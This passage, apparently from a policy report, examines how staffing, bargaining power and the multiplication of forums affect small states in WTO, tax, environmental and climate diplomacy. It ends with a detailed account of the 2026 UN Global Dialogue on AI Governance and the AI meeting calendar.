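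### How much the number of meetings mattered at the WTO

A mission of four people cannot follow 147 meetings a week, so parallel committees must have reduced what small delegations contributed to some of them. It is less clear whether these delegations missed much that they wanted to attend. Of the 20 small states without a Geneva mission in 2006, 19 had one in New York and 16 had one in Brussels. They could have moved someone to Geneva, but apparently thought their few diplomats were more useful working on the UN and on aid and trade relations with the EU. This was partly a free choice, though a state with a larger ministry would not have had to make it.

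Delegations could also defend their interests without attending every meeting, because the WTO decides by consensus and a coalition can block a text with far less work than it takes to write one. The study *African Agency in Global Trade Governance* describes how African states and other developing countries rejected European and Japanese attempts to add the subjects first raised in Singapore. Apecu likewise found that African members were more effective when they worked through coalitions, and they had joined 18 of them in the Doha talks. Coalitions were less useful in the regular committees, where members mostly deal with their own particular interests, and the shortage of staff was more apparent there.

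A coalition can block a proposal only while the other side keeps negotiating in the same forum. Since 2017, groups of WTO members have negotiated on electronic commerce and investment among themselves. A coalition loses its veto over the first draft if it stays out of such talks, but joining them means more meetings to attend.

### Tax: from the UN to the OECD, and partly back

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, wrote the early model treaties on which country may tax a company working across borders. Two of its drafts show how attendance could affect the rules. Officials mostly from the Americas met in Mexico City in 1943, while European governments were at war, and produced a model that favoured the country where income arises. European governments attended the next meeting, in London in 1946, and the new draft moved taxing rights back towards the country where the investor is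 based. Most poor countries receive more investment than they make, so the Mexican version suited them better.

The UN took over this work on tax treaties but closed its Fiscal Commission in 1954. An organisation of European governments took it up two years later, and its successor, the OECD, published a model treaty in 1963. Finance officials from member countries wrote the model, and most later tax treaties drew on it. The UN published its own model for developing countries in 1980, but it used much of the OECD text. Small states outside the OECD could attend UN meetings on tax, but their main obstacle in these decades was exclusion from the body that produced the influential text.

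In 2016 the OECD opened its Inclusive Framework to any country that would apply four minimum standards against tax avoidance, which OECD and G20 governments had agreed on the year before. From 2017 the EU also made acceptance of the standards one of the tests for staying off its tax blacklist, which gave small financial centres a strong reason to join. To get a seat, they had to accept standards that others had written.

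In October 2021, 136 of the framework's 140 members agreed on a deal that included a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to sign, and none of them is a small state. Small members may have been content with the deal, afraid of reprisals or unable to work out its effects in time, and it is not possible to tell which from their signatures alone.

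After President Trump rejected the deal in 2025, the United States obtained much better terms when the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the minimum tax. In January 2026 the framework adopted a package that put this exemption into practice. It had more than 145 members by then, according to IBFD's *UN Tax Convention Debates Intensify over Mutual Administrative Assistance*. A small delegation could not have got such an exemption for its own companies, even with excellent tax lawyers, because few governments would have feared its retaliation.

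### The UN tax convention

African governments led the move back to the UN, where every member has a vote. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms of reference for a tax convention by 119 votes to nine, with 43 abstentions. The United States voted against them and walked out of the first organisational meeting in February 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN talks, links the demand for new rules to falling development finance and to digital companies that sell in a country without premises there.

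The negotiating committee planned nine sessions, three a year, and is to submit the convention and two protocols in 2027, according to IISD's *Inside the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026). One protocol covers taxes on cross-border services and the other tax disputes. The committee works in three streams, one for each text, as IBFD explains. The Nairobi session in November 2025 lasted eight working days, and the New York sessions in February and August 2026 lasted about ten each. A country that attended all three would need its tax expert for nearly six working weeks, not counting travel and preparation. The sixth session falls in late 2026.

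Much of the first year of the UN tax convention negotiations passed before delegations had firm text to amend. The leaders of each stream write the working papers. Alemayehu's *Where Does the Nairobi Session of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations Take Us?* reports that delegates in Nairobi discussed a provisional draft outline of the convention. Detailed drafting began in February 2026, and a zero draft was out by August. AOSIS has asked organisers of other UN talks to avoid this kind of slow start.

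Small delegations have again worked through a group so that they need fewer staff. At the August session, the African Group supported keeping the convention's articles on objectives and principles as drafted, according to Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026). One speaker can defend wording for 54 countries, including those whose tax officials did not attend.

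The UN talks have added to small states' workload because the Inclusive Framework continues in Paris. But small states have a vote on the UN text and can usually send someone from their New York mission, even if that person is not a tax specialist. The convention's usefulness will depend largely on whether the countries where the biggest companies are based accept it. The growing number of forums probably explains very little of what small states lost on tax before 2025, because for most of that time too few forums with any power would let them in.

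### Separating staff from bargaining strength

The 2008 survey in *Manoeuvring at the Margins* offers a rough way to separate the two causes. Researchers asked negotiators and officials from small states how much influence they expected to have with a large trading partner, such as the EU or the United States, and with a partner whose economy was similar in size to their own.

| Expected influence | With a large partner | With a partner of similar size |
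|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 27 |
| Moderate | 22 | 38 |
| Low | 52 | 18 |
| None | 16 | 1 |

About a quarter of respondents expected high or moderate influence over a large partner, but more than three-quarters did over one of their own size. Largely the same people, with the same training and the same few colleagues, answered both questions, so a shortage of staff at home cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because a small partner also has fewer staff than the EU, and respondents reported expectations, not results. But fear of reprisals supports the same conclusion. Of 61 negotiators, 35 often worried that a partner would withdraw trade preferences, and 25 often worried about losing aid. No study had checked whether donors punished difficult negotiators.

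Disputes give firmer evidence because they have outcomes. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, challenged American restrictions on internet gambling at the WTO and won, so it had, or could obtain, enough legal expertise. The United States did not comply. Arbitrators then allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, which put little pressure on an economy the size of the United States.

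Benin had eight officials working on multilateral trade, none of them full time. But its energetic ambassador in Geneva, Samuel Amehou, visited every delegation he could, and with three other African countries Benin made American cotton subsidies a central issue in the Doha talks. The four countries received promises of aid but no cut in the subsidies. They had decided against bringing a WTO dispute, partly because they traded too little with the United States to retaliate. Brazil did bring one, and in 2010 the United States agreed to pay it about $147 million a year while the dispute remained unsettled. Brazil also had more lawyers than Benin, but Benin's reasons for not bringing a dispute suggest that the ability to retaliate mattered more.

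Statistics separate the effects of staff and bargaining power less well. Apecu found that members with a larger share of world trade and higher income per person tended to speak more and make more proposals, but such countries often have both more staff and more to bargain with. Some exceptions suggest that a country's delegates matter. Kenya, with 0.08% of world trade, spoke more often in the Doha talks' main committee than any other African member, including South Africa with 0.68%.

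These cases suggest that staffing mostly affects whether a small state raises an issue, understands a text and claims the concessions available to it, while bargaining strength mostly decides whether a powerful state changes its behaviour. Bargaining strength is likely to matter for AI too, because some trade agreements contain rules that affect it. For example, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 limits when governments may demand a company's source code and algorithms. If such clauses spread through bilateral deals, as stricter patent rules did after TRIPS, a small state could attend every AI forum and still have signed away, in a trade negotiation, some of its options for regulating AI.

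## Past cases where small states gained from having several forums

Weaker states have also changed forums, usually by moving a subject from a body where market size counts to one where every member has a vote. Developing countries of all sizes did this with plants and medicines. But small states led the campaigns on climate change and the right to a clean environment, so those campaigns are better evidence of what a small delegation can do.

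### Plant genetic resources

For most of history, anyone could collect seeds and wild plants and breed new varieties from them. Commercial breeders in industrialised countries gradually won exclusive rights over their varieties through national laws and a 1961 treaty. In 1980, the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms. Companies could still collect plants in developing countries for free, but those countries increasingly had to pay for the varieties companies bred from the plants.

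*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) describes how a coalition of mainly Latin American countries put plant genetic resources on the agenda of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which is open to all states and where developing countries dominated. In 1983 FAO members adopted a non-binding undertaking that declared all plant genetic resources, including commercial varieties, a common heritage that should be freely available. Eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations. The United States, Canada and Japan stayed out even after members agreed on a softer interpretation in 1989. Raustiala and Victor call the undertaking "largely a symbolic victory".

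Developing countries then sought to own their genetic resources rather than share them, because many of them had come to believe that their forests held valuable genes. In 1991 a Costa Rican institute sold the drug company Merck the right to search the country's rainforest for useful material. That same year, FAO members recognised states' sovereign rights over their plant resources, in almost the same words that negotiators were drafting for the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention, adopted in 1992, requires its members to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly with the countries that provide them. The United States opposed this clause and did not ratify the convention.

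The FAO undertaking also had some effect on TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Existing rules on plants contradicted each other, and the TRIPS negotiators could not agree on a single approach. They required countries to protect new plant varieties, but let each choose between patents and an effective system of its own. A small state with no seed industry could therefore write a more lenient law than the American one.

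Open membership and a large coalition made these gains possible, and environmental groups helped by supporting the idea of sovereign ownership. But the coalition reversed its position within eight years. The work was also hard to follow, because by the 1990s more than a dozen intergovernmental committees dealt with plant genetic resources and different ministries attended them. Agriculture ministries dominated the FAO and environment ministries the biodiversity convention, while the more powerful trade ministries negotiated TRIPS. Raustiala and Victor conclude that the FAO and the convention had little effect on the flow of genetic resources. Powerful states sometimes used the convention as a "holding pen" for demands they wanted to keep out of the WTO.

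Governments later adopted a binding FAO treaty that restored shared access to many food crops. It also recognised farmers' rights, which cover the traditional crops that generations of farmers have improved. Bjørnstad (2004), in *Breakthrough for 'the South'*, used the treaty to study how much influence developing countries have in such negotiations.

### Access to medicines

TRIPS allows a government to license a cheaper copy of a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent, but countries that tried to lower drug prices in the 1990s came under heavy pressure. In 1998, for example, 39 drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper.

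Developing countries and campaigners raised the problem in health and human rights bodies. In 1999 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it to monitor how trade agreements affected public health. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights voted 52 to none, with only the United States abstaining, to call for access to medicines in epidemics such as AIDS. The companies dropped their South African case the same month.

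The African Group then took the argument back to the WTO. At its request, the council that oversees TRIPS discussed access to medicines in June 2001, according to IISD's *Doha Round Briefing Series*. In November, trade ministers meeting in Doha agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. Of the cases here, this is the closest to Helfer's strategy of winning support in a friendlier forum and then bringing it back to the main one.

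Ministers created few new rights. Correa and Ido (2021) see the declaration's main contribution as confirming that governments could use the exceptions TRIPS already contained. But ministers did let the poorest countries put off patents on medicines until 2016, a deadline that WTO members later moved to 2033. They also promised a solution for countries that had no drug factories and so could not use a licence at home. The resulting procedure was so cumbersome that Rwanda, the first country to use it, received its medicines only in 2008, and hardly any country has used it since.

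The health and human rights resolutions were probably not the only reason for success at Doha. Rich countries wanted to launch a new trade round and needed developing countries to agree. The United States had also threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic after the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, which made it awkward to tell poorer countries that they could not do the same. The resolutions gave the African Group agreed wording to cite, but it is hard to say how much they helped.

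The case required little from individual delegations, because the African Group negotiated together and campaigners supplied much of the legal analysis and publicity. Even African countries with no resident delegate at the WTO benefited.

The United States accepted the Doha Declaration but kept seeking stricter patent terms in bilateral deals. The declaration's wording still mattered enough that American and European trade officials opposed any mention of the declaration in a later UN text on chronic diseases, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *What the 2001 Doha Declaration Changed*.

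### Costa Rica and the right to a clean environment

Costa Rica worked on this campaign with the Maldives, Morocco, Slovenia and Switzerland, all small states except Morocco. In 2012 the five persuaded the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, a body of 47 elected members, to appoint an independent expert on human rights and the environment. The expert, John Knox, suggested in 2018 that states could recognise a right to a healthy environment through a new treaty, an addition to an existing treaty, or a resolution. The five governments chose a resolution, which Knox thought would be fastest.

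Duncan Villalobos (2023), in *El reconocimiento del derecho humano a un ambiente limpio, saludable y sostenible*, describes the talks from inside the group. The five states began informal consultations in 2019 and had held more than 30 meetings by mid-2020, when the pandemic was slowing them down. They then held two workshops and five rounds of joint negotiation, followed by many bilateral ones. They gave up the word "safe" because its French equivalent suggested public security, but refused to drop the paragraph that recognised the right. When one opponent admitted that it would call a vote even if the group accepted all its proposals, the group withdrew the concessions it had made. The opponent then proposed ten amendments, and the Council rejected them all. On 8 October 2021 the Council adopted the resolution by 43 votes to none, with China, India, Japan and Russia abstaining.

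Opponents also tried to delay the resolution by arguing that it was in the wrong forum. Some delegations said the subject belonged in the General Assembly, because not every state sits on the Council. But some of the same delegations had said that Geneva was the proper place when Bolivia took a right to water to the Assembly in 2010. A second forum can give opponents a reason to postpone a decision in the first.

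Costa Rica and its partners next took the resolution to New York. They had to explain the subject again, because most UN debate on it had taken place in Geneva and delegates in New York knew relatively little about it, according to OpenGlobalRights' *The end of the beginning*. This fits the idea that knowledge and contacts transfer poorly between forums, even within the UN. Supporters organised an expert seminar and a diplomatic retreat. Costa Rica's New York mission and its partners led consultations from June 2022, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Recognized by United Nations* (2022), and on 28 July the Assembly adopted the resolution by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

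The campaign took ten years from the expert's appointment, even with five missions sharing the work. UN agencies and NGOs sponsored events, and more than 1,100 civil society groups signed a letter of support. The five governments had worked together on the subject since 2012, which gave them the kind of experience Arias considers important.

The resolution is not legally binding. The United States voted for it, the first "new" right it had supported at the UN in more than 50 years, but then said that the right was not part of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Britain and India made similar objections. Campaigners have still used it in court. Lehigh University mentions cases from Thailand to the United States, where mining communities cited it in environmental lawsuits.

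### The small islands in the climate talks

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) has negotiated on climate change since 1990. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on the group's behalf, an international insurance scheme for countries that lose land to the sea, but governments did not agree on a fund for climate losses until 2022. In 1994 AOSIS submitted the first draft of an emissions protocol, which would have required industrialised countries to cut their carbon dioxide by 20% by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set an average cut of about 5%, with a later deadline.

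The group's best-known success is the 1.5°C limit on global warming. AOSIS (2026) says it was the first to call for this limit, when others thought it unrealistic. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

One speaker can represent all 37 AOSIS members. The group has also relied on outside lawyers since its early years, first from a London non-profit and more recently from New York University. However, AOSIS won these concessions mainly by staying in one forum for three decades, so they show the value of a persistent group more than that of several forums.

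Its record with powerful states is mixed. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States formally left the agreement in early 2026, and global emissions are still rising.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) used the 2026 talks on a UN declaration about sea level rise as a second forum, besides the climate talks, for subjects that it argued "have no other home". It wanted the declaration to protect island states' maritime zones, and their statehood if they lose land. Other delegations kept bringing in the climate talks' disputes over finance and emissions. Those subjects matter greatly to AOSIS, but it asked to leave them out because they could have blocked the declaration.

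### Vanuatu and the International Court of Justice

Vanuatu has about 320,000 people. Its climate minister, Regenvanu, argues in *ICJ Advisory Opinion and Small Island States' Access to Climate Justice* that the climate agreements offer few remedies for harm already done. Vanuatu therefore sought an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court. Such an opinion sets out the law but does not bind any state. Only certain UN bodies can request one, and the General Assembly can do so by a simple majority. Chin (2023) recounts most of the steps up to the Assembly's request in *The greatness of small*.

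| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Law students at the University of the South Pacific propose the idea |
| September 2021 | Vanuatu's government announces the campaign |
| Early 2022 | Vanuatu appoints two envoys, one for New York and one for the Pacific and other regions |
| July 2022 | Three groups of Caribbean, Pacific and African states have signalled support |
| August–September 2022 | Vanuatu assembles a core group of 18 states to draft the request |
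| November 2022 – February 2023 | The group publishes a zero draft, holds three informal consultations and revises the text |
| 29 March 2023 | The Assembly adopts the request by consensus, with 132 co-sponsors |
| December 2024 | 96 states take part in two weeks of hearings |
| July 2025 | The court delivers a unanimous opinion |
| 20 May 2026 | The Assembly adopts a resolution supporting the opinion |

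The core group came from every UN region and included Germany, the only G7 member. Costa Rica and Morocco joined after their campaign for a right to a clean environment, so some diplomatic experience carried over. By the deadline of 1 March 2023, 105 states had signed up as co-sponsors, enough to win a vote if anyone had called one. More than 1,700 civil society groups also supported the request, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN General Assembly Seeks World Court Ruling on Climate Change* (2023).

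Vanuatu could not have done the legal work with its own staff. Regenvanu reports that the country has no dedicated international law unit and only a handful of government lawyers who know the subject. None of its ten missions abroad is in The Hague, where the court sits, and the journey there takes two to three days each way. Its Brussels mission has two diplomats, who also cover the United Kingdom. Blue Ocean Law, a small firm based in Guam, assembled a team that included professors from Oxford, Cambridge and Paris, and many Pacific states relied on lawyers who worked for free.

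The opinion gave Vanuatu a finding it had not won in the climate talks, that the general duty to prevent significant harm to other countries also applies to climate change. Some high-emitting states had argued that their duties came only from the climate treaties. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and repair the damage. The judges also described a clean, healthy and sustainable environment as a human right essential to other rights. Costa Rica's group had persuaded the Assembly to recognise the same right.

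Vanuatu then returned to the Assembly to get states to accept the opinion, which proved harder than requesting it. According to iNFOnews, the US State Department told its diplomats to ask other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw its draft resolution. Vanuatu refused but made concessions. It replaced a call to phase out fossil fuels with a weaker one for a "transition away" from them, and dropped a proposed register of climate damage, as the climate news outlet Drilled reports. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the eight opponents, along with Liberia, itself a small state.

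Drilled also suggests that Vanuatu's focus on the resolution was probably one reason the opinion made little impression at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. This is the most direct evidence in these cases that a small state's work in one forum can reduce its influence in another, though it is only one outlet's judgement.

Neither the opinion nor the resolution can force a powerful state to cut its emissions. Their main effect so far has been in national courts. Greenpeace, for example, used the opinion in a successful case against the Netherlands over climate protection for the Caribbean island of Bonaire. A Brazilian judge cited it when ordering a coal plant and mine to close, but an appeal court has suspended that order. The next steps at the UN are a report by the Secretary-General in 2027 on how to advance compliance and a new debate in 2028, according to Northeastern University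 School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

Two other island states, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu, chose a different court. They set up a commission of small island states that could request an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea without a vote in the General Assembly. In May 2024 the tribunal found that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, which states have a duty to prevent. Its opinion was narrower than the ICJ's, but the two governments started the process almost by themselves.

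### What the successful cases have in common

In every case, the small or developing countries had a seat and could not easily be outvoted by a few rich states. At the UN they had enough votes to win. At the WTO and in the climate talks, which work by consensus, they could withhold their agreement.

They also had a great deal of unpaid or outside help, usually from lawyers or campaigners, which makes the staff costs look lower than they were. A small state working on a dull but important subject, such as technical standards for testing AI systems, might not attract unpaid lawyers or support from 1,700 civil society groups.

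Allies mattered as much as outside help. Standing groups such as AOSIS and the African Group spread the work among their members, while Costa Rica and Vanuatu built small groups of committed states from several regions. Large groups helped show support, but a few governments did most of the drafting.

The campaigns with the clearest results also made specific requests that built on existing law. The African Group wanted confirmation of exceptions already in TRIPS. By the time Costa Rica's group proposed a right to a clean environment, more than 150 countries already recognised it in their own laws. Vanuatu asked judges what existing law required. Nearly all AI texts are voluntary, so a similar campaign on AI would have to rely largely on human rights law and other general rules.

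Long diplomatic experience probably helped too, but the evidence is weaker because none of these accounts compares experienced teams with new ones. Not every case depended on having several forums. The African Group and Vanuatu clearly gained by taking a subject from one body to another, but AOSIS achieved most of its results in a single body.

Most of the texts behind these gains were non-binding or left each government to decide how far to comply. Accepting them required little of powerful states at first, which may explain why those states allowed the gains. When Vanuatu asked for more specific commitments in 2026, the 2023 consensus broke down.

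These cases were included because the small states succeeded, so they cannot show how often small states fail. Chin notes that Palau considered asking the same court for a climate opinion in 2011 but gave up when it saw how strong the political backlash would be. To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to follow every attempt from the start. Arias's list of agenda items could supply part of the record, but it leaves out campaigns that governments abandon before making a formal proposal.

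## Records from the AI talks of 2025 and 2026

The AI talks are too recent for case histories like those of Vanuatu and Costa Rica, but they have produced timetables, transcripts and statements. The best-documented meeting is the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

### Who came to Geneva and who spoke

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to the United Nations, so at least 30 UN members sent nobody. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. Many more countries attended than the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier.

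Most of the delegations did not address the plenary. The programme set aside three and a half hours over the two days for government statements. The United Nations transcripts, *Setting the Scene* for the first day and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* for the second, contain 56 statements, four for groups and 52 for single countries. After the last statement, the chair closed the session and apologised to those who had not been able to speak. They could still email their statements for publication on the website.

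Small states and African states together made more than half of the national statements, but the island states were almost absent.

| Group (some countries are in more than one) | Share of UN members | National statements | Share of national statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small states | 56% | 18 | 35% |
| African states | 28% | 18 | 35% |
| Alliance of Small Island States | 19% | 2 | 4% |

The count of small states leaves out Portugal and the United Arab Emirates, which have slightly more than ten million people each. Adding them would raise the share to 38%.

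The African figure supports the view that exclusion has been a large part of the problem. Most African governments had joined none of the seven earlier initiatives that the UN's advisers counted in 2024, yet they used more than their share of the speaking time once a forum was open to them. The figure for small island states is evidence against that view. The Dialogue was equally open to them, but only the Maldives and Singapore spoke, and none from the Pacific or Caribbean. Many island states have no mission in Geneva, and the Pacific ones have some of the longest and most expensive journeys there.

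Speaking order also depended on rank. The first six speakers were all from small states: the presidents of Estonia and Georgia, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, El Salvador's vice-president, and the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini. Deputy prime ministers came next, then mostly ministers until time ran out. A country represented only by an ambassador probably had little chance of speaking. A small state can get an early speaking slot by sending its prime minister, but few prime ministers can spend two days on AI.

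The statements averaged a little under four minutes each. At that pace, hearing all 163 delegations would have taken about ten hours, most of the Dialogue's two days. A forum that includes every country can therefore give each one very little time, which is a drawback of replacing many small forums with one large one.

Small delegations can speak through group statements, but these were subject to the same strict time limit as individual ones. Microphones switched off automatically when a speaker's time was up, and the transcript of Uruguay's statement for the G77 breaks off in the middle of the last of its four proposals.

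### The request to avoid simultaneous sessions

The G77 made the clearest statement in the AI talks that overlapping meetings are a problem for small delegations. At a consultation in New York on 8 April, three months before the Dialogue, it thanked the co-chairs for trying to avoid simultaneous sessions and asked them to keep doing so, because many of its delegations were relatively small and overlaps could limit their participation.

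The final timetable still had clashes. The four thematic discussions, where governments could go into detail, took place two at a time. On the first afternoon, the discussion of AI's opportunities and effects coincided with the one on closing gaps in skills and computing power. On the second morning, the United Nations timetable has the discussion of safe AI and compatible rules at the same hours as the one on human rights. The United Nations recording of the safety discussion, *Thematic discussion 3*, confirms the starting time and runs for nearly three hours.

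The co-chairs had planned simultaneous discussions from an early stage. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026) allowed up to two at once. The note is undated, but it contains two other features that the G77 criticised in April, so it is probably close to the version the group had seen. Comparing it with the final timetable gives a rough measure of the group's influence.

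| The G77's request in April | Draft programme | Final timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid simultaneous sessions | Up to two discussions at once | Two pairs of discussions |
| More time for government statements | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Keep those statements in one block | Two parts | Two parts |
| More time with the Scientific Panel | One hour | One hour |
| Drop the second-day recap and lengthen the discussions | Recap, then two-hour discussions | No recap listed, and three-hour discussions |
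| Cover AI's environmental effects | Not in any theme | Not in any theme |

The co-chairs appear to have met two of the six requests. Other delegations may have asked for the same changes, so they cannot be credited to the G77 alone. In Geneva, an official of the UN Environment Programme noted that the environment was missing from the list of themes and hoped to see it named in 2027 (United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*).

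The group's requests were partly in conflict. The four thematic discussions fit into five hours because they ran in pairs. Running them one after another in the same five hours would have left 75 minutes for each. The General Assembly had limited the whole Dialogue to two days, and government statements also needed time. The co-chairs could have avoided clashes by shortening the discussions, but a small delegation might not have gained much from a 75-minute session that opened with a panel of experts.

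A single delegate could attend only two of the four discussions. Speakers had to register beforehand, so they had to choose without knowing how the discussions would develop. The UN streamed the Dialogue online and published machine-made transcripts, so it is easier to find out what happened there than in the Assembly's informal consultations. However, delegates who rely on the transcripts can't respond during the discussion.

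These clashes probably did little to reduce small states' influence over rules, because the Dialogue had no text to negotiate. Similar clashes would matter more if governments decided that a later session should negotiate an outcome.

### Three events in one week

The Dialogue was one of three events in the same conference centre that week. According to Digital Watch's *ITU to host AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva*, the annual World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum, on digital policy, ran from 6 to 10 July, and the ITU's AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July. In *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), the IPU, the global organisation of national parliaments, called the week the largest concentration of international AI governance activity so far.

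On the morning of 7 July, a government had four events to choose from: two thematic discussions, the WSIS Forum and the summit. A team of three could cover both discussions and one of the other events, but a single delegate could cover only one of the four.

Holding the events together still saved money. A country without a mission in Geneva paid for one journey instead of three, and for most small delegations that is probably worth some missed sessions. Some clashes also left diplomats with an easy choice. ITU's *Agenda and Programme* (2026) lists a university workshop on preparing students for the digital economy at 10:00 on 6 July, during the Dialogue's plenary.

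The ITU held its second annual AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva on 10 July 2025, co-chaired by officials from the United Arab Emirates and France. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reported participants from around 170 countries. At the opening, the host said that attendance had risen from 1,500 to more than 9,000 in a year and that 76% of participants came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). Less than seven weeks later, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue, which has almost the same name. A government could reasonably have wondered why it needed both, though only the Global Dialogue has a mandate from all UN members.

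### A year of AI meetings for a mission of three

The table lists the main AI meetings of 2026 from the point of view of a hypothetical small state's mission in New York. The mission has three diplomats, one of whom covers AI along with several other subjects. The state has no mission in Geneva or Paris and belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI.

| 2026 | Meeting | Could the mission attend? |
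|---|---|---|
| 13 January | First consultation on the Global Dialogue, New York | Yes |
| Early February | Third REAIM summit on military AI, Spain | Only if invited, and probably with someone from the capital |
| Mid-February | AI summit, New Delhi | Only if invited, and probably with someone from the capital |
| February | Council of the Global Partnership on AI | No, members only |
| March, and late August to early September | Talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva (two weeks in all) | Yes, with two long trips |
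| 8 April | Second consultation on the Dialogue, New York | Yes |
| 8 and 13 May | Consultations on the Dialogue's four themes, New York | Yes |
| June | G7 summit, France | No, unless invited |
| 6–10 July | Global Dialogue, WSIS Forum and AI for Good, Geneva | Partly, with one traveller |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and governance meetings, Shanghai | Yes, with another long trip |
| Late September | Opening debates of the General Assembly, New York | Yes, but the whole mission is busy |
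| October–December | General Assembly committees, New York | Partly |
| Through the year | OECD and UNESCO meetings, Paris | OECD no; UNESCO only with travel or help from another embassy |

The meetings open to this country between January and early September add up to about 23 days. Apart from the three events in Geneva in July, none overlap. One officer could physically attend them all, but would have to make three trips to Geneva and one to Shanghai. The New York consultations were easy to attend because they met on only four days in five months.

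Following the AI calendar is harder than these dates suggest. An officer who went to both Geneva and Shanghai in July without returning in between would be away for 15 days, leaving the mission short a third of its diplomats. The main annual meeting on sustainable development in New York falls in the same month. The 23 days also exclude travel, preparation, reports home, and the technical work of the ITU and other standards bodies.

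Scheduling clashes are worst in the autumn, when the General Assembly's six committees all meet at once. AI can come up in at least three of them, those on disarmament, economics and human rights. A mission with three diplomats could cover those three committees only by ignoring the others. Most of the competing demands on the mission's time then come from the rest of the UN's agenda, so closing a few AI forums would do little to help.

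A well-connected country such as Estonia has a more crowded calendar, with two summits and a meeting of the Council of the Global Partnership on AI in February 2026 alone. Yet Estonia did not seem overloaded in Geneva, where it provided a co-chair of the Dialogue and the first government speaker, and its president appeared in one of the thematic discussions. Other small states may not cope as well, because Estonia has unusually good digital expertise and chose to make AI a priority.

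Predictable dates would help any small mission plan. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended a sequenced plan for the Dialogue's work and a transparent, predictable process, similar to what AOSIS had asked for in other UN talks.

### Who led the resolutions

Drafting and chairing are better evidence of contribution than a plenary speech. The table lists who led five of the General Assembly's resolutions on AI.

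| Subject | Adopted | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | December 2023 | Austria |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | United States |
| AI capacity-building | July 2024 | China |
| Military AI | December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea |
| Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain |

Two small states, Austria and Costa Rica, led or jointly led two of the five resolutions. Both have well-organised foreign services and had worked on related subjects for years. The two broadest resolutions on civilian AI came from the countries with the biggest AI industries, as one would expect if market power decides who sets the agenda. The American resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140, but a mission can co-sponsor a text just by signing it, so these numbers don't show who changed the wording.

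Unlike the other leaders, Costa Rica and Spain mediated among all members instead of promoting their own draft. A small neutral country is an attractive mediator on a subject that divides the United States and China.

### Small states as chairs and spokespeople

Small states play a large part in chairing the Dialogue. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to succeed those of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people, and its ambassador will help set the list of speakers and their speaking times for 2027. No Caribbean island state spoke in the government plenaries in 2026.

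People other than the two ambassadors also chaired sessions. The United Nations invited member states to apply to co-chair one of the thematic discussions, and Gabon's digital minister co-chaired the first with an executive from the AI company Yellow.ai. Co-chairing gives a government a visible role for one afternoon's work, but with a moderator and a panel of experts, the chair has limited influence over the discussion.

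Some small states spoke for much larger groups. Uruguay, with about 3.4 million people, delivered the G77's statements in New York on 8 April, 8 May and 13 May and in Geneva on 6 July, and so presented the group's requests from the early consultations to the plenary. This role gives a small mission a say in a text that more than 130 governments support, but the mission also has to collect their views and settle their disagreements. Lesotho told the plenary that it chairs the African Union's committee on communications and ICT, and Switzerland also spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

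Singapore made its main contributions outside the Dialogue. Its minister described work with ISO and the IEC on a standard method for testing generative AI, and with researchers on priorities for AI safety. Chile's minister recommended that governments look to certifications such as ISO's and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. Singapore thus had some influence, even on a larger country on another continent, without anyone negotiating a text. But few small states can afford engineers and researchers as Singapore can.

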